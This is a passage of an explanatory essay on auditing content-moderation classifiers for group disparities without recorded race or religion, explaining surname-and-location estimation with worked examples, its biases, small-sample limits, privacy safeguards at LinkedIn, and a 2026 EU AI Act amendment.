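Suspending a user needs much stronger evidence than any published forecast provides. A hateful post the user has already written is better evidence than a score. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of what Reddit users did after moderators removed their posts, found that the wording of the removal message had little effect on people who had posted harmful or illegal content. It recommends penalties that increase in steps. It also found that users complied more, and censored themselves less, when the notice came from a bot rather than a human moderator's account.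 A platform could therefore have a person make the decision and a bot send the notice.

### Auditing without recorded race or religion

ProPublica could compare Black and white defendants because the county had recorded their race. Platforms usually have no such record. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of about 6% of its American members, from a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates group differences for the rest.

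The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and places:

chance of belonging to a group = (share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group's population who live in the area) / (the same product added up over all groups)

For example, suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a certain area is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.02% = 0.012% and 0.4 × 0.005% = 0.002%, so a person with that surname in that area has a 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.002) ≈ 86% chance of being Black.

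The auditor never assigns this person to a race. If a model wrongly flags them, the auditor adds 0.86 of a wrong flag to the Black total and 0.14 to the white total. The person also counts as 0.86 of a member of the Black group and 0.14 of a member of the white group. Dividing each group's wrong flags by its size gives an estimate of its wrong flags per member. LinkedIn has used such estimates to audit two ranking systems and found no statistically significant disparities, but those systems recommended things to users and did not moderate them.

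These estimates can understate a real gap. Suppose that every user of a platform belongs to group A or group B, and that half of the users have an 80% chance of belonging to group B and the other half have a 20% chance. The model wrongly flags 0.25% of group A and 0.50% of group B, and within each group this rate doesn't vary with name or address. The method would estimate 0.33% for group A and 0.42% for group B, so a twofold difference would look like a difference of about a quarter.

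Other ways of using the guesses can exaggerate a gap. Suppose the model's mistakes depend on local slang, so that it wrongly flags 0.6% of people from either group in areas where 80% belong to group B, and 0.2% in equally populated areas where 80% belong to group A. The true rates would be 0.52% for group B and 0.28% for group A, but an auditor who labelled each person with their most likely group would report 0.6% and 0.2% respectively. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used car insurance prices to compare audits based on guessed race with audits based on the race North Carolina voters had stated, and found distortions in both directions.

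Without an assumption about how mistakes arise, an auditor can calculate only a range for the gap between groups. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows this for true positive and true negative rates. When flags are very rare, the range is nearly useless. In the example where the model wrongly flags 0.25% of one group and 0.50% of the other, the auditor's figures would be consistent with every wrongly flagged person belonging to group A or every one belonging to group B.

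Asking the flagged people which group they belong to would help, but few would answer. If 6% of the 250 innocent people flagged in group A and the 500 in group B did, the auditor would have about 15 and 30 answers. Small numbers also make a real gap hard to tell from chance. LinkedIn reports a disparity when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. With 5,000 people in each group, that test would usually miss a gap between a rate of 0.25% in one group and 0.50% in the other.

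The method would not work on many platforms, because a pseudonym has no surname to look up. Tonneau and colleagues could infer even the country of only about a quarter of Twitter users. The census tables also cover race and ethnicity in the United States but not religion. An audit of how a platform treats Muslims would need a voluntary survey or test posts, though test posts show how a classifier handles the topic, not how the platform treats Muslim users.

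Guessing people's race also creates a list that someone could misuse. Osoba and colleagues warn that staff might use the data for another purpose or identify individuals from the totals, and that this would most harm the groups the audit is meant to protect. At LinkedIn, one team holds the race estimates and another holds the model's results. The teams combine the two datasets in encrypted form, decrypt only the group totals and then delete the individual estimates.

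An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026 lets developers process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Developers of high-risk systems must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, according to DLA Piper.
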